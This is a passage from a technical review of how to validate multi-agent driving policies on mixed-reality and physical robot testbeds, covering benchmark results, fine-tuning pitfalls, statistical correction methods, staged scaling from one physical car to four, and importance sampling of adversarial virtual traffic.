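| Hand-tuned, conservative | 0.67 ± 0.25 | 0.77 ± 0.21 | 0.585 ± 0.120 |
| Hand-tuned, aggressive | 0.70 ± 0.10 | 0.63 ± 0.12 | 0.50 ± 0.00 |
| Car-following model | 0.67 ± 0.09 | 0.73 ± 0.11 | 0.53 ± 0.03 |

The learned controller differs from a standard MARL policy. At each time step, a car starts with a preferred command and finds the closest one that satisfies a set of safety constraints. These constraints keep the car in its lane, at a distance from the car in front, and with room for a merging car. A neural network learns the preferred command and how cautiously to apply the constraints. It trains by reducing a loss that combines driving performance with constraint violations, without a reward signal. A roadside computer sets the order in which cars pass each merging point,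 so no car has to coordinate with more than three others.

A MARL policy at an unmanaged intersection has neither the safety constraints nor the coordinator. Its success rate could be much lower on the same testbed, so the Boston figures are not evidence that such policies transfer well. Safety constraints alone do not ensure success, since the two hand-tuned controllers also used them and 23% to 50% of their cars failed. The car-following model is a fairly weak baseline for this task because its standard formula reacts to the car in front and has no rule for merging.

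Ahmad and colleagues do not state how many runs they averaged, but the number can be partly inferred from their results. With five cars per run, an average success rate of 0.67 requires at least three runs, with 10 of 15 cars succeeding. The figure of 0.585 ± 0.120 is exactly what two runs with rounded success rates of 0.67 and 0.50 would give. If the learned controller had three runs at each of the three traffic levels, its perfect record covers nine runs, and if those runs were independent, a failure rate of up to 28% remains plausible. Its advantage over the other controllers is more convincing than that limit suggests because it appears at all three levels, but it does not establish that the learned controller almost never fails.

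The researchers divided the average fuel use and travel time of successful cars by the success rate, so that a controller could not look efficient because one car arrived quickly while the rest crashed. In twelve-car traffic, this gives the car-following model a travel time of 57.2 and the learned controller 44.3. Without the adjustment, the car-following model's successful cars averaged about 30, faster than the learned controller's. They may have had easier routes, so the difference does not show that the simpler model drives better. Still, the adjusted figure combines success rate and travel time, which a reader would want to see separately. With five cars, even the learned controller's adjusted travel time (37.6) was longer than the aggressive controller's (36.2) and the car-following model's (34.8), although the researchers describe their controller as superior on every metric and at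 every traffic level.

The number of physical cars in these runs is unclear. Ahmad and colleagues used five robots for fine-tuning, which would not be "more than half" of a ten-car or twelve-car group. Either they used more robots in the larger evaluation runs, or the phrase applies only to some runs. In a five-car run, all the cars could have been physical.

Every car, physical or virtual, succeeded with the learned controller, so its combined success rate is also the rate for each kind. With the other controllers, physical and virtual cars could have had very different success rates that the combined scores don't show. A success rate of 0.50 with twelve cars means that six failed. If five of the twelve were physical, the failures could include all five of them or none.

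### Tuning and testing on the same testbed

Ahmad and colleagues first trained their controller in simulation with 5, 10 and 12 vehicles. They then ran it on the mixed fleet of 12, recorded one episode, updated the controller, and repeated this once. After about 1,500 training iterations, the loss, which training tries to reduce, had returned to its level in simulation. They repeated the training with five random seeds and describe the remaining gap as virtually zero.

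That result is limited evidence that a small amount of testbed data can correct the controller's errors there, because the loss was measured on the training data, and a neural network can fit two recorded episodes without improving on new ones. The success rates are better evidence because they come from later runs, but those runs used the same testbed and the same three traffic levels as training. The rates also measure performance after fine-tuning, so they don't estimate zero-shot transfer. Measuring the effect of fine-tuning would also have required the controller's success rate on the testbed beforehand.

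Fine-tuning can also fit a policy to the faults of its testbed. If the link adds 80 ms of delay, a policy tuned through that link may learn to brake 80 ms early. Its score on the testbed will improve, but a deployed car without the link will brake too soon, and the car behind may not be prepared for it. A tracking system that always places the cars 3 cm too far left could cause the same problem. More trials on the same testbed would make the score more precise but would not correct the error.

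The comparison between controllers also becomes less even. The learned controller had adapted to the testbed, while the researchers set the parameters of two of the other controllers by hand. A fairer test would use the same amount of testbed data to adjust each controller, whether a person or an algorithm makes the changes.

In the turf-mat test at Clemson, fine-tuning raised the best intersection policy's success rate from below 50% to about 75%. The policy's original training had varied the simulated surface friction by up to ±0.1, which apparently did not prepare it for turf. Its gap on the normal floor was only 4.12%, which gave no indication of this problem, and its success on the mat likewise does not show how it would perform on gravel.

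A team that needs to fine-tune should divide its testbed conditions before it starts. It might tune on the bare floor and the turf mat with robots 1 to 3, and reserve a rubber mat, robot 4 and a list of unused starting positions for the final test. The team scores the policy before tuning, then scores the tuned policy under the familiar conditions and once under the reserved ones. If the three success rates are 50%, 80% and 55%, most of the 30-point improvement applies only to the floors and robots used for tuning. If the team then tunes the policy for the rubber mat, it will need another surface for the next final test.

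## Checking mixed-reality results against all-physical trials

A team that measures 85% success with one physical car and three virtual ones doesn't yet know how often four physical cars would succeed. It can't learn this from more mixed-reality runs, so it needs all-physical trials of the same policies, with the same starting positions and conditions. If the testbed predicts those results well, the team has some reason to trust it in similar cases that are too expensive to stage with a full fleet.

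Mixed-reality results still need to be compared with all-physical trials after each part of the testbed has been checked. The twin may pass every floor mark on time and the link may lose no messages, yet the virtual cars may still grip the road better than real ones.

### The missing comparison

A search of arXiv papers from June 2025 onwards found no study that tested the same MARL policy in mixed reality and in all-physical trials under matched conditions, but one search can easily miss a paper. The Clemson trials never used more than one physical car. Ahmad and colleagues do not state how many robots were physical in each run, so it is unclear whether any runs were all-physical.

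The closest case to a comparison of mixed-reality and all-physical trials is *PRIMAL3* (2026), a learned planner for robots that must reach goals on a grid without colliding. Its developers ran eight physical robots on a 10 × 10 map, then eight physical robots with 92 virtual ones on a 32 × 32 map. Both demonstrations succeeded, but the map and the number of robots changed along with the share of virtual robots, so the runs cannot isolate the effect of using virtual robots. Of the 9,900 ordered pairs of robots in the larger run, only 56 (0.6%) consisted of two physical robots. The policy also chooses only moves between neighbouring grid cells, and a separate controller drives each robot to its chosen cell. Small errors in the robots' motion therefore matter less than they would for a policy that sets throttle and steering.

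A laboratory with eight robots could make the missing comparison on the smaller map. It would run all eight, then replace some with virtual robots and repeat the runs from the same starting positions.

### The Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab benchmark

Beerwerth and colleagues' benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab compares plain simulation, a digital-twin simulation and an all-physical lab, but has no mixed-reality condition. It can still show how well a fitted vehicle model predicts collisions between real cars, and a mixed-reality test might use that kind of model to control its virtual cars.

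The researchers trained their policies in plain simulation with four cars at one intersection, using about four million samples of experience. They then ran the policies, without further training, on a larger map that also has a highway loop with on- and off-ramps. Each car's policy receives 32 numbers that describe things like the car's distance from the lane edges and the positions of nearby cars. It outputs a speed and a steering angle.

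Three training runs with different random seeds produced three policies. Each policy was tested three times from each of three sets of starting positions, which gives 27 runs per setting. Every run had three cars and lasted 18 seconds. The researchers measured the starting positions in the lab and used the same ones in both simulations. After a collision in the lab, the cars were put back near their last valid positions.

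The benchmark uses four metrics:

- The collision rate is the number of collisions between cars per 100 m that the cars drive in total. A collision starts when two cars' outlines overlap for at least 0.3 seconds and ends when they stay apart for 0.5 seconds. This keeps noise in the position estimates from producing false collisions.
- Lane violations are the metres driven outside the lane per 100 m, with a tolerance of 10% of the car's width, or about 1 cm.
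- Centreline deviation is the average sideways distance from the middle of the lane.
- Average speed shows whether the cars became hesitant.

| Setting | Collisions per 100 m | Metres outside lane per 100 m | Centreline deviation | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 0.37 ± 1.33 | 46.0 ± 6.7 | 5.0 cm | 0.76 m/s |
| Digital-twin simulation | 2.10 ± 2.80 | 38.8 ± 9.6 | 4.1 cm | 0.77 m/s |
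| All-physical lab | 4.49 ± 6.26 | 41.1 ± 7.2 | 4.4 cm | 0.73 m/s |

The ± figures are standard deviations between runs. Three cars at these speeds together cover about 40 m in 18 seconds, so one collision in a run means a rate of about 2.5 per 100 m. Over all 27 runs, the averages work out to roughly 4 collisions in plain simulation, 24 in the digital-twin simulation and 48 in the lab.

Even the digital-twin simulation, with its fitted vehicle model, had less than half the lab's collision rate. A mixed-reality test that used the same model for its virtual cars might also produce too few collisions. The benchmark does not measure how much of the difference would remain if one or two of the cars were physical.

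The policies also drove about 40% of the distance outside their lanes in every setting. The benchmark is therefore useful for studying transfer, but its results are not evidence that these policies are ready for deployment.

#### The trajectory-following controller

In plain simulation, each car carries out the policy's speed and steering commands directly. In the other two settings, software turns the commands into a short planned path. It predicts where the car will be after each command, gets the next command from the policy, and repeats this for several steps. For the rest of the path, it holds the speed constant and gradually straightens the steering. A trajectory-following controller then keeps the car on that path.

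The rise from 0.37 to 2.10 collisions per 100 m could therefore come from the controller, the more realistic vehicle model, the imperfect sensors or a combination. The controller probably also explains why the cars stayed in their lanes better in the lab than in plain simulation. Beerwerth and colleagues think it smoothed abrupt steering. Someone who looked only at lane violations might have concluded that the policies worked better on real hardware.

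Comparing the lab with the digital-twin simulation is fairer than comparing it with plain simulation, because the lab and the digital twin both use the controller. Running plain simulation with the same controller would have helped to isolate the controller's effect, but would have required a substantial redesign of the training simulator. To make a fair comparison between mixed-reality and all-physical runs, a team should give its virtual cars the same control software as the physical ones.

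Beerwerth and colleagues consider the collision rate the most consistent indicator of performance, because it was the only metric that worsened at every step. A team should choose its metric before the trials, because choosing one afterward on the grounds that its results came out in the expected order can make a gap look more regular than it is.

The collision rule may also work differently in the lab. Simulated cars may be able to overlap, depending on how the simulator handles contact, while real cars stop or bounce apart. When real cars touch, their measured outlines overlap only if the camera system places them slightly closer together than they are, so the rule could miss some collisions and the lab's true rate could be higher than 4.49.

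#### How certain the increase is

The lab's collision rate is 2.39 per 100 m higher than that of the digital-twin simulation. If all the runs were independent, the standard error of this difference would be:

√(2.80²/27 + 6.26²/27) ≈ 1.32

The 95% interval then runs from about −0.2 to 5.0, so the real cars may have collided anywhere from about as often as the simulated ones to more than three times as often. The increase from plain simulation to the lab is clearer, with an interval of about 1.7 to 6.5, but it includes the effect of the controller.

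The runs are not fully independent because only three training seeds produced the policies. If one policy tends to cut corners, all nine of its lab runs may have extra collisions. The interval is then probably too narrow for predicting how a fourth policy would transfer. Matched starting positions may make the comparison more precise, but readers would need each run's collision rate to calculate a paired interval, and the published means and standard deviations are not enough.

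Beerwerth and colleagues also give interquartile means, which average only the middle half of the runs. Their interquartile mean for plain simulation, 0.47 collisions per 100 m, does not fit the mean and standard deviation. With a mean of 0.37, only about four of the 27 runs could have had a collision, so the middle half should average zero. The ordinary means are therefore safer to use.

#### The abandoned five-car trials

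Dropping the five-car trials because of their frequent collisions made the work manageable but narrowed the claim. The benchmark measures the gap at a group size the policies could handle fairly well, but not at one where they struggled.

Those abandoned trials could have been especially useful for checking the digital-twin simulation. If the simulation had also predicted frequent collisions with five cars, a team could use it to look for the largest workable fleet without damaging hardware. If it had predicted few collisions, the team would know not to trust it for larger groups. Even a few runs would help distinguish these cases, so a team should publish results from every condition it tries, including those it abandons.

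### KlaskTron and the motor model

When a simulator predicts hardware results badly, one specific part of it may be the cause. *KlaskTron* (Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in a robotic version of the tabletop game KLASK. Two players each use a magnet under the board to move a striker and try to knock a ball into the other's goal. The policies, which set a striker's velocity 50 times a second, learned in simulation by playing against earlier versions of themselves.

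In the first simulator, the motors followed commands almost perfectly. The researchers added domain randomisation, but the policies failed immediately on the hardware. The researchers then recorded the real motors following scripted circles, diagonals and straight lines, and used the recordings to train a small neural network to predict the next velocity from the last ten time steps of commands and velocities. Its typical error was 0.013 m/s, for commands of up to 0.7 m/s. With this model in the simulator, policies transferred to the hardware without further training, even with domain randomisation switched off.

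The main text gives the length of the recordings as 12.5 minutes, but the appendix gives it as 23.2 minutes. Either way, the model needed less than half an hour of motor data.

This result supports modelling the motors carefully, but it is weaker evidence against domain randomisation. The published ranges cover friction, bounciness and the ball's mass, but not how quickly the motors respond, which was the simulator's main error. Randomising the motor delay might also have helped. Ramachandran and colleagues do not report trial counts or success rates for the two simulators, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

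According to Duckietown, domain randomisation reduced the gap for multi-agent driving policies by 90% on another physical testbed, which used small cars. That percentage does not show how large the remaining gap was. The researchers also found diminishing returns, and one policy became overly conservative.

KlaskTron uses real strikers and a real ball, so it is not a mixed-reality test. A mixed version with one physical striker and a virtual opponent would still have exposed the motor problem, because it affects each striker separately. But a virtual striker cannot hit a real ball, so the simulator would have to model the ball and every impact. In ten games against a recreational human player, the policy blocked or struck the ball an average of about 12 times per game. It won one game and often missed the ball by 0.5 to 1.5 cm. The magnetic connection contributed to these misses, because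 it lets the striker lag by about 0.4 cm when it changes direction. A mixed test could reveal that lag, but not whether the simulated impacts were realistic.

Any mixed-reality team can use the same kind of motor check before running all-physical trials. The team sends identical commands to a physical car and to the model that moves the virtual cars, then compares their speeds and positions. If the physical car needs 30 cm to stop and the virtual one only 20 cm, the virtual cars will probably avoid collisions that physical cars would not. The team can then correct the model before putting several physical cars at risk.

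### Correct rankings and correct failure rates

A testbed can rank policies correctly and still underestimate how often each one fails. A correct ranking is enough for choosing which policy to develop further, but a team that wants to predict a fleet's crash rate also needs accurate failure rates.

Pearson's correlation, r, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. If xᵢ is policy i's success rate in mixed reality and yᵢ its rate in all-physical trials:

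r = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all policies. A value of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. Spearman's correlation uses the same formula but replaces each score with its rank. It is 1 whenever both tests put the policies in the same order.

Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) also takes into account how much a wrong ranking would cost. For each policy, the team finds every other policy that the testbed places on the wrong side of it. It then takes the largest difference in all-physical success among those pairs, or zero if there are none. MMRV is the average of these values over all policies. Here are two invented sets of all-physical results for the same three policies:

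| Policy | Mixed-reality success | All-physical success, example 1 | All-physical success, example 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| B | 85% | 80% | 80% |
| C | 70% | 45% | 45% |

In both examples, the testbed wrongly ranks A above B, and Spearman's correlation is 0.5. In example 1, the mistake would lower the success rate by only 5 percentage points, so MMRV is (5 + 5 + 0)/3, or 3.3 points. In example 2, it would lower the success rate by 30 points, so MMRV is 20 points.

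None of these measures detects an error that shifts every policy's failure rate by the same amount. If three policies fail in 5%, 10% and 15% of mixed runs but in 25%, 30% and 35% of all-physical runs, both correlations are 1 and MMRV is zero, even though the best policy fails five times as often in the all-physical runs. A team should therefore report each policy's difference in failure rate between mixed and all-physical runs alongside any ranking measure.

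*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) compares simulated and physical trials of a single robot arm that handles household objects. Four learned policies and an agent based on a language model each attempted the same 45 layouts in both settings.

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model agent that uses Galaxea 0.5 for grasping | 84% | 64% | 20 points |
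| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 13 points |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 31 points |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% | 31 points |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% | 9 points |

Simulation and the real arm ranked the policies in the same order, so Spearman's correlation is 1 and MMRV is zero. But simulation overestimated every success rate by a different amount, so the gaps between policies differed too. Galaxea 0.5 led GR00T N1.7 by 11 points in simulation and by 29 on the real arm. The mismatch arose partly because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, and so easier to knock out of place.

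Hickok suggests treating simulated success as an upper bound on real performance. That fits these five policies but may not hold for another policy or simulator. The 95% interval for MMRV extends to 16.9 points, so a substantial ranking error remains possible. Hickok cites a study in which policy rankings from SIMPLER, the simulation benchmark that introduced MMRV, agreed only weakly with new real-world results. A team should therefore check its own testbed rather than rely on a good result from someone else's.

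The choice of policies strongly affects these measures. A random ranking has a 1 in 6 chance of being right with three policies, but only 1 in 120 with five. Including very bad policies can also make a testbed look better than it is. Suppose three good policies succeed in 80%, 82% and 84% of mixed runs but in 74%, 72% and 70% of all-physical runs. The mixed runs put them in reverse order, and r is −1. Adding an untrained policy that scores 0% in both tests raises r to 0.996, although Spearman's correlation is still only 0.2. The comparison should therefore focus on policies the team might realistically choose between.

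### Correcting mixed-reality results with physical runs

A team that can afford some all-physical runs can use them to estimate the testbed's error and correct for it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, developed a method of this kind for robot arms, with simulation as the cheap test. In one version, the estimate is:

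corrected success rate = (1/N) × Σ Mⱼ + (1/n) × Σ (Yᵢ − Mᵢ)

For mixed reality, the first sum would cover N mixed runs, where Mⱼ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The second would cover n separate pairs of runs, each with one mixed result Mᵢ and one all-physical result Yᵢ from the same starting position. The average difference within the pairs would correct the success rate from the N mixed runs.

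Suppose that 340 of a team's 400 mixed runs succeed, a rate of 85%. The team then picks 30 more starting positions at random from the same range and does one mixed and one all-physical run from each:

| | All-physical run succeeds | All-physical run fails |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed run succeeds | 20 | 5 |
| Mixed run fails | 1 | 4 |

In the 30 pairs, 25 mixed runs and 21 physical runs succeed, so the testbed overestimates success by 4/30, or 13.3 percentage points. Subtracting this from 85% gives a corrected rate of 71.7%.

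The differences within the pairs have a variance of about 0.182, so the standard error is:

√[0.182/30 + (0.85 × 0.15)/400] ≈ 0.080, or 8.0 points

The physical runs alone give a success rate of 70% with a standard error of 8.4 points. The mixed runs therefore improved the precision by about as much as three more physical runs would have. They contribute so little because six of the 30 pairs disagree. Even 4,000 mixed runs in place of the 400 would reduce the standard error only to 7.8 points.

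The next table keeps the 21 physical successes and changes how often the paired runs disagree.

| Disagreements in 30 pairs | Corrected success rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2, both with a mixed success and a physical failure | 78.3% | 4.9 points |
| 6, as above | 71.7% | 8.0 points |
| 10, with 7 mixed successes and 3 physical successes | 71.7% | 10.4 points |

With two disagreements, the result is about as precise as one from 88 physical runs. With ten, it is less precise than the result from the 30 physical runs alone, so the team would do better to ignore the mixed runs. The overall success rates in the pairs are the same with six disagreements as with ten, so similar averages do not show that extra mixed runs will help. That depends on how often the two tests agree on individual runs.

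If no pair disagrees, the formula gives a standard error of 1.8 points, which is too small. Even after 30 pairs without a disagreement, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be almost 10%.

#### Giving the mixed runs less weight

The simple correction gives the mixed results full weight even when they predict the physical ones badly. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, instead multiply the results of the cheaper test by a weight that depends on how well they predict the expensive ones. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is:

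(1/n) × [1 − ρ² × N/(N + n)] × Var(Y)

Here ρ is the correlation between the paired results, and Var(Y) is the variance of the physical results. In the example with six disagreements, ρ is about 0.49 and the best weight is 0.56. That weight gives an estimate of 70.9%, with a standard error of 7.4 points. If ρ were zero, the best weight would also be zero, and the team would use only its physical runs.

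This correlation compares runs of one policy, unlike the correlations used for ranking, which compare different policies. A testbed can rank five policies correctly and still fail to predict which starting positions will make one of them crash.

Published results show how much the benefit depends on this run-by-run correlation. They all come from studies that combined simulation with real runs, and none of those studies tested a mixed-reality testbed.

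| Study and test | Correlation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, distance to nearest vehicle at intersections | 0.995 | 82.9% less variance |
| Luo and colleagues, speed tracking by a four-legged robot | 0.07 | 0.3% less variance |
| Badithela and colleagues, arm with a single-task policy | 0.72 | Over 25% of hardware trials saved |
| Badithela and colleagues, arm with a general policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% of hardware trials saved |
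| Badithela and colleagues, the same policy, three starting positions | −0.05 | None |

In the driving test, 138 pairs and 781 extra simulated runs gave the same precision as 807 real drives. The correlation was high partly because the simulator reconstructed each scene from the log of the real drive. A multi-agent test is likely to have a lower correlation, because one car braking late can change what every other car does afterwards.

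Badithela and colleagues increased the agreement between real and simulated results in two ways that a mixed-reality team could copy. They used the same random seed for the real and simulated versions of each run, which matters when a policy draws its actions at random. For each real run, they also averaged 20 simulated runs that started from different positions within a 2 cm square. Recording a graded result, such as the smallest gap between two cars, can also help because it shows whether a run almost failed, which a plain success or failure doesn't show.

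The team should also repeat some all-physical runs from the same starting positions. If two physical runs give different results in 15% of cases, the team cannot expect a mixed run to predict every physical result, even on an excellent testbed.

When runs cannot be paired, *X4Val* (2026) trains a neural network to predict real-world results and uses its predictions in a similar correction. Training the network requires real-world results, so physical trials are still necessary.

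All of these corrections have limits with small samples. Badithela and colleagues warn that a weighted method like Luo and colleagues' can produce intervals that are too narrow, and they use wider intervals that are valid for any number of runs. Luo and colleagues say their method estimates average performance and may miss rare, dangerous failures.

### Planning the comparison

All-physical trials are easiest with small groups at low speed, such as three miniature cars. A team can start there, but good agreement between mixed-reality and all-physical results for three miniature cars does not validate the testbed for twelve cars or for full-size ones. The team should also include some crowded scenes and difficult starting conditions, because a testbed that predicts only easy successes has little value.

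The only planned difference within each pair of runs should be whether the co-players are physical or virtual. As in the mixed-reality trials, the team freezes the policy, matches the starting positions and varies the order of the runs.

The team can also use the all-physical runs to test the collision check, by feeding the cars' measured positions into the simulator's overlap calculation and comparing the output with video of the real contacts. If the video shows twelve collisions and the calculation detects nine, the mixed-reality test is probably missing collisions too. The team should correct the calculation before attributing the difference between the mixed-reality and all-physical results to the virtual cars' behaviour.

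The team then has to decide how large a difference in success rate it can accept, such as 5 percentage points. It should set this margin before the trials and require the whole 95% interval for the difference to lie inside it. In the example with six disagreements, that interval runs from 29 points lower in the physical runs to 2 points higher. This range includes zero, but also an error large enough to make the testbed useless for predicting failures. If the two tests have the same average success rate, the team needs about 150 pairs to confirm agreement to within 5 points when the tests disagree in 10% of pairs, and about 310 when they disagree in 20%.

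Few teams will manage that many, so most can confirm only a wider margin. They can still look for a consistent pattern in the disagreements. If the disagreements occur mainly when two cars pass closely, and the mixed runs succeed while the physical runs fail, the virtual cars may brake too well or the test may omit a physical interaction. If the physical runs succeed and the mixed runs fail, delay in the link is a likely cause. After repairing the testbed, the team needs new pairs to check the repair.

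A new policy can also make an earlier validation out of date. If a team has checked its drone testbed only with policies that keep drones a metre apart, a policy that flies them 20 cm apart needs new all-physical trials for comparison, starting with the closest passes, because downwash affects drones more at close range.

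## Replacing virtual agents with real ones and moving to full scale

Once a policy works with one physical car and three virtual ones, a team can replace the virtual cars one at a time, which limits the damage from any new failure and makes its cause easier to trace. Full-size vehicles brake, turn and sense differently from model cars, so a team that changes scale has to start again with one physical vehicle.

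### Four stages for four cars

In the four-car intersection, every car runs the same policy. With k real cars there are k(k − 1) ordered pairs of real cars, so most of the interactions between them appear only in the last two stages.

| Physical cars | Physical pairs (of 12) | Physical groups of three (of 4) | New in this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | One car's real braking, steering and battery, and the delay in the link |
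| 2 | 2 | 0 | Contact, blocked views, and the errors of two real cars in one encounter |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | Chain reactions among three real cars |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | The full load on the radio and tracking system, with no simulated cars left |

The team first runs the checks and trials described so far with one physical car. It should not add more if the emergency stop ever fails, if the car's twin jumps without explanation, or if the success rate falls well below the rate in simulation. Fixing these problems at this stage puts only one car at risk.

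Before two cars drive in the same space, they can drive on separate patches of floor while their virtual twins meet in one virtual intersection. Both cars then physically brake and steer but can't touch. If the success rate drops in this setup, the two cars' motion errors are probably combining badly. If it drops only when the cars share the same space, the team should look at contact, sensing and alignment. Alignment matters much more with two cars. A 5 cm offset between the floor and the virtual intersection does no harm when a single car drives in an open space, but two cars that are each 5 cm off in opposite directions can be 10 cm closer together than their twins.

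There are six ways to choose which two of the four cars are physical. At a symmetrical intersection these reduce to two kinds, cars from opposite arms and cars from neighbouring arms, and the team needs to test both. If the simulator scores a real collision as a miss, the team should stop the programme at this stage, because the earlier scores may have left out collisions too.

With a third physical car, the team can test the chain described at the start, in which car A brakes late, B steers around it and C hits B. If collisions occur that the team did not expect from the simulation or the two-car runs, it should stop and find out whether those collisions happen only with all three cars. Testing will also be slower, because each collision may require resetting three cars.

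With four physical cars, the simulator no longer controls any traffic, though it may still supply the lanes and compute the score. If the policy will run on the cars' onboard computers after deployment, the team should have moved it there in the first stage. Otherwise, the last stage changes both the other agents and the computer running the policy, and a drop in success could come from either. Failures that appear only at this stage may come from the radio or the tracking system, so the team should check their logs before retraining the policy.

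Each stage also needs a limit on failures, set before the stage begins. Suppose 15% of runs failed with one physical car, over enough runs to trust the figure. The team plans 40 runs with two physical cars and will stop if 11 or more fail. If the failure rate has not changed, this rule stops the programme needlessly about 3% of the time. If the rate has doubled to 30%, the rule stops the programme about 69% of the time. The team can therefore add another car if fewer than 11 runs fail, but that result is only weak evidence that the failure rate has not risen.

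### Changes that require an earlier stage

Teams repair and retrain as they go, and some of those changes undo earlier results.

| Change | Return to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New policy weights | Plain simulation, then one physical car | Every car that runs the policy now behaves differently, including the virtual ones |
| New tyres, motors, batteries or on-board computer | One physical car | The car may respond differently to the same command |
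| New sensors or detection software | One physical car with sensor injection, then two | Only a second physical car can test whether real cars detect each other |
| New radio or message rate | Two physical cars | Messages between real vehicles first appear at this stage |
| Higher speeds or smaller gaps | One physical car for braking, then two for close passes | Both stopping distance and physical influence may change |
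| A fifth car | Plain simulation, then four physical cars and one virtual one | The new car changes the task for the other four |

A team that goes back to an earlier stage doesn't have to repeat everything. It can begin with the starting positions that previously led to failures or near misses, since a bad change will often show up there first. But the count of successful runs starts again from zero.

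Software that looks unchanged can also behave differently on a new computer. *Simulation to Reality* (Klüner, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025), a survey of vehicle testbeds and their software, points out that variations in message delay or execution order can make even deterministic programs give inconsistent results. For example, a car might act on a neighbour's new position in one run and on the old position in the next. Replaying the same recorded inputs on both computers is a quick way to find such differences before any car moves.

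### Why model cars do not predict full-size ones

Success at small scale does not carry over directly to full scale, because speed, inertia, friction and delay scale differently. For example, a 22 cm model car is about 1/18 the length of a 4 m car, but the length ratio alone does not determine which full-size speed corresponds to the model's 2 m/s.

The equivalent speed for the full-size car could be 36 m/s, at which both cars cover about nine of their own lengths per second. It could also be 8.5 m/s, which keeps v²/L the same for both cars, where v is speed and L is length. In the table, both cars are assumed to brake at 7.8 m/s² and to receive commands 50 ms late.

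| | Model car at 2 m/s | Full-size car at 8.5 m/s | Full-size car at 36 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car lengths per second | 9.1 | 2.1 | 9.1 |
| Braking distance, in car lengths | 1.2 | 1.2 | 21 |
| Distance covered during the delay, in car lengths | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.45 |

Neither speed matches the model in every row. At 36 m/s, the delay has the same relative effect, but the full-size car needs 21 car lengths to stop and the model needs about one. A policy that learned to brake at the last moment could work well in the laboratory and crash on a motorway. At 8.5 m/s, the braking distances match in car lengths, but the model travels four times as many car lengths during the delay. Its delay would have to fall to about 12 ms to match the full-size car.

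Scale also affects turning. A 1/18-scale model with the same shape and density as the full-size car has 1/18⁵ of the car's rotational inertia, but its tyres can produce 1/18⁴ of the torque. The model's angular acceleration can therefore be 18 times as high, so a late swerve that works for the model may be impossible for the full-size car.

*A Scaled Testbed for Vehicle Control* (1999) approached this with the Buckingham Pi theorem, a method for reducing a physical problem to ratios without units. Two vehicles that obey the same equations will move alike if all those ratios match. This check was more formal than the one in the testbed developers' earlier work, which compared the vehicles' measured responses.

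A team can improve some of the ratios in software. Limiting the model's braking to about 0.43 m/s² makes it stop in 21 of its own lengths, as the full-size car does from 36 m/s. However, the model's tyres then never come close to losing their grip, so the test gives little information about emergency braking on a wet road.

In *From Small-Scale to Full-Scale* (2024), Schäfer and Alrifaee assessed how far small-scale results transfer, working at the CPM Lab, the miniature-car testbed behind the three-car benchmark. Beerwerth and colleagues cite the group's conclusion that small testbeds suit motion planning. That makes the order in which cars cross a junction a better candidate for transfer than the exact gap they leave, though the order can still change at full scale if it depends on how quickly a car can stop. *A Survey on Small-Scale Testbeds for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024),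 which compares 23 testbeds, also lists the transition from small to full scale as one of three open challenges.

Few groups can repeat all four stages with full-size vehicles. Of the 13 full-scale testbeds and test vehicles that Klüner and colleagues list, 12 have a single vehicle and one has four. They suggest cost as the likely reason. Full-scale evidence about interaction therefore comes mostly from tests of one real vehicle among virtual ones, so how the virtual agents behave is especially important.

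### A real car in adversarial virtual traffic

The best-documented example is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a *Nature* study from the University of Michigan. The team drove a real Lincoln MKZ among virtual traffic on two closed test tracks, a 4 km highway loop and Mcity's urban streets. The Lincoln ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, with conventional planning and control software. The learned agents were in the virtual traffic, so the study is evidence about the testing method, not about how well a MARL policy drives.

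Because crashes are rare in ordinary traffic, Feng and colleagues trained the virtual traffic to create danger at selected moments. Software finds the nearby vehicle best placed to cause a crash and the manoeuvre that would cause it, such as cutting in. A neural network then sets the probability that the vehicle carries out that manoeuvre. The other vehicles continue to follow a model of natural driving.

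#### Reweighting the crashes

Simply counting the crashes in such traffic would make the car look far too dangerous. The correction, known as importance sampling, gives each crash a weight:

estimated crash rate = (1/n) × Σ Iᵢ × pᵢ/qᵢ

Here n is the number of runs, and Iᵢ is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The probability of the traffic's behaviour in run i is pᵢ under natural driving and qᵢ in the test. If a manoeuvre has a probability of 0.0001 under natural driving and 0.1 in the test, a crash that follows it has a weight of 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001.

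Suppose the team does 1,000 runs. The manoeuvre occurs in 100 of them, and 20 of those end in a crash. The raw crash rate is 2%, but the weighted estimate is 20 × 0.001/1,000, or 2 in 100,000. This is the rate we should see in natural traffic if the manoeuvre occurs once in 10,000 runs and causes a crash a fifth of the time.

Runs without the manoeuvre have a weight of 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.1. One crash in such a run would raise the estimate by about 0.0011, 55 times as much as the 20 other crashes combined. The team should therefore check for crashes in these runs before it trusts a low estimate. When a run contains several sampled decisions, its weight is the product of their ratios, so a run with two manoeuvres like the one above would have a weight of one in a million.

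In a simulated test on a two-lane highway, the raw crash rate in the adversarial traffic was 3.21 per 1,000 runs, about 20,000 times the natural rate of 1.58 per 10 million. After weighting, the two rates agreed to within the precision of the test. That precision was limited even in simulation, because the 234 million natural runs contained only about 37 crashes.

#### How the traffic learns

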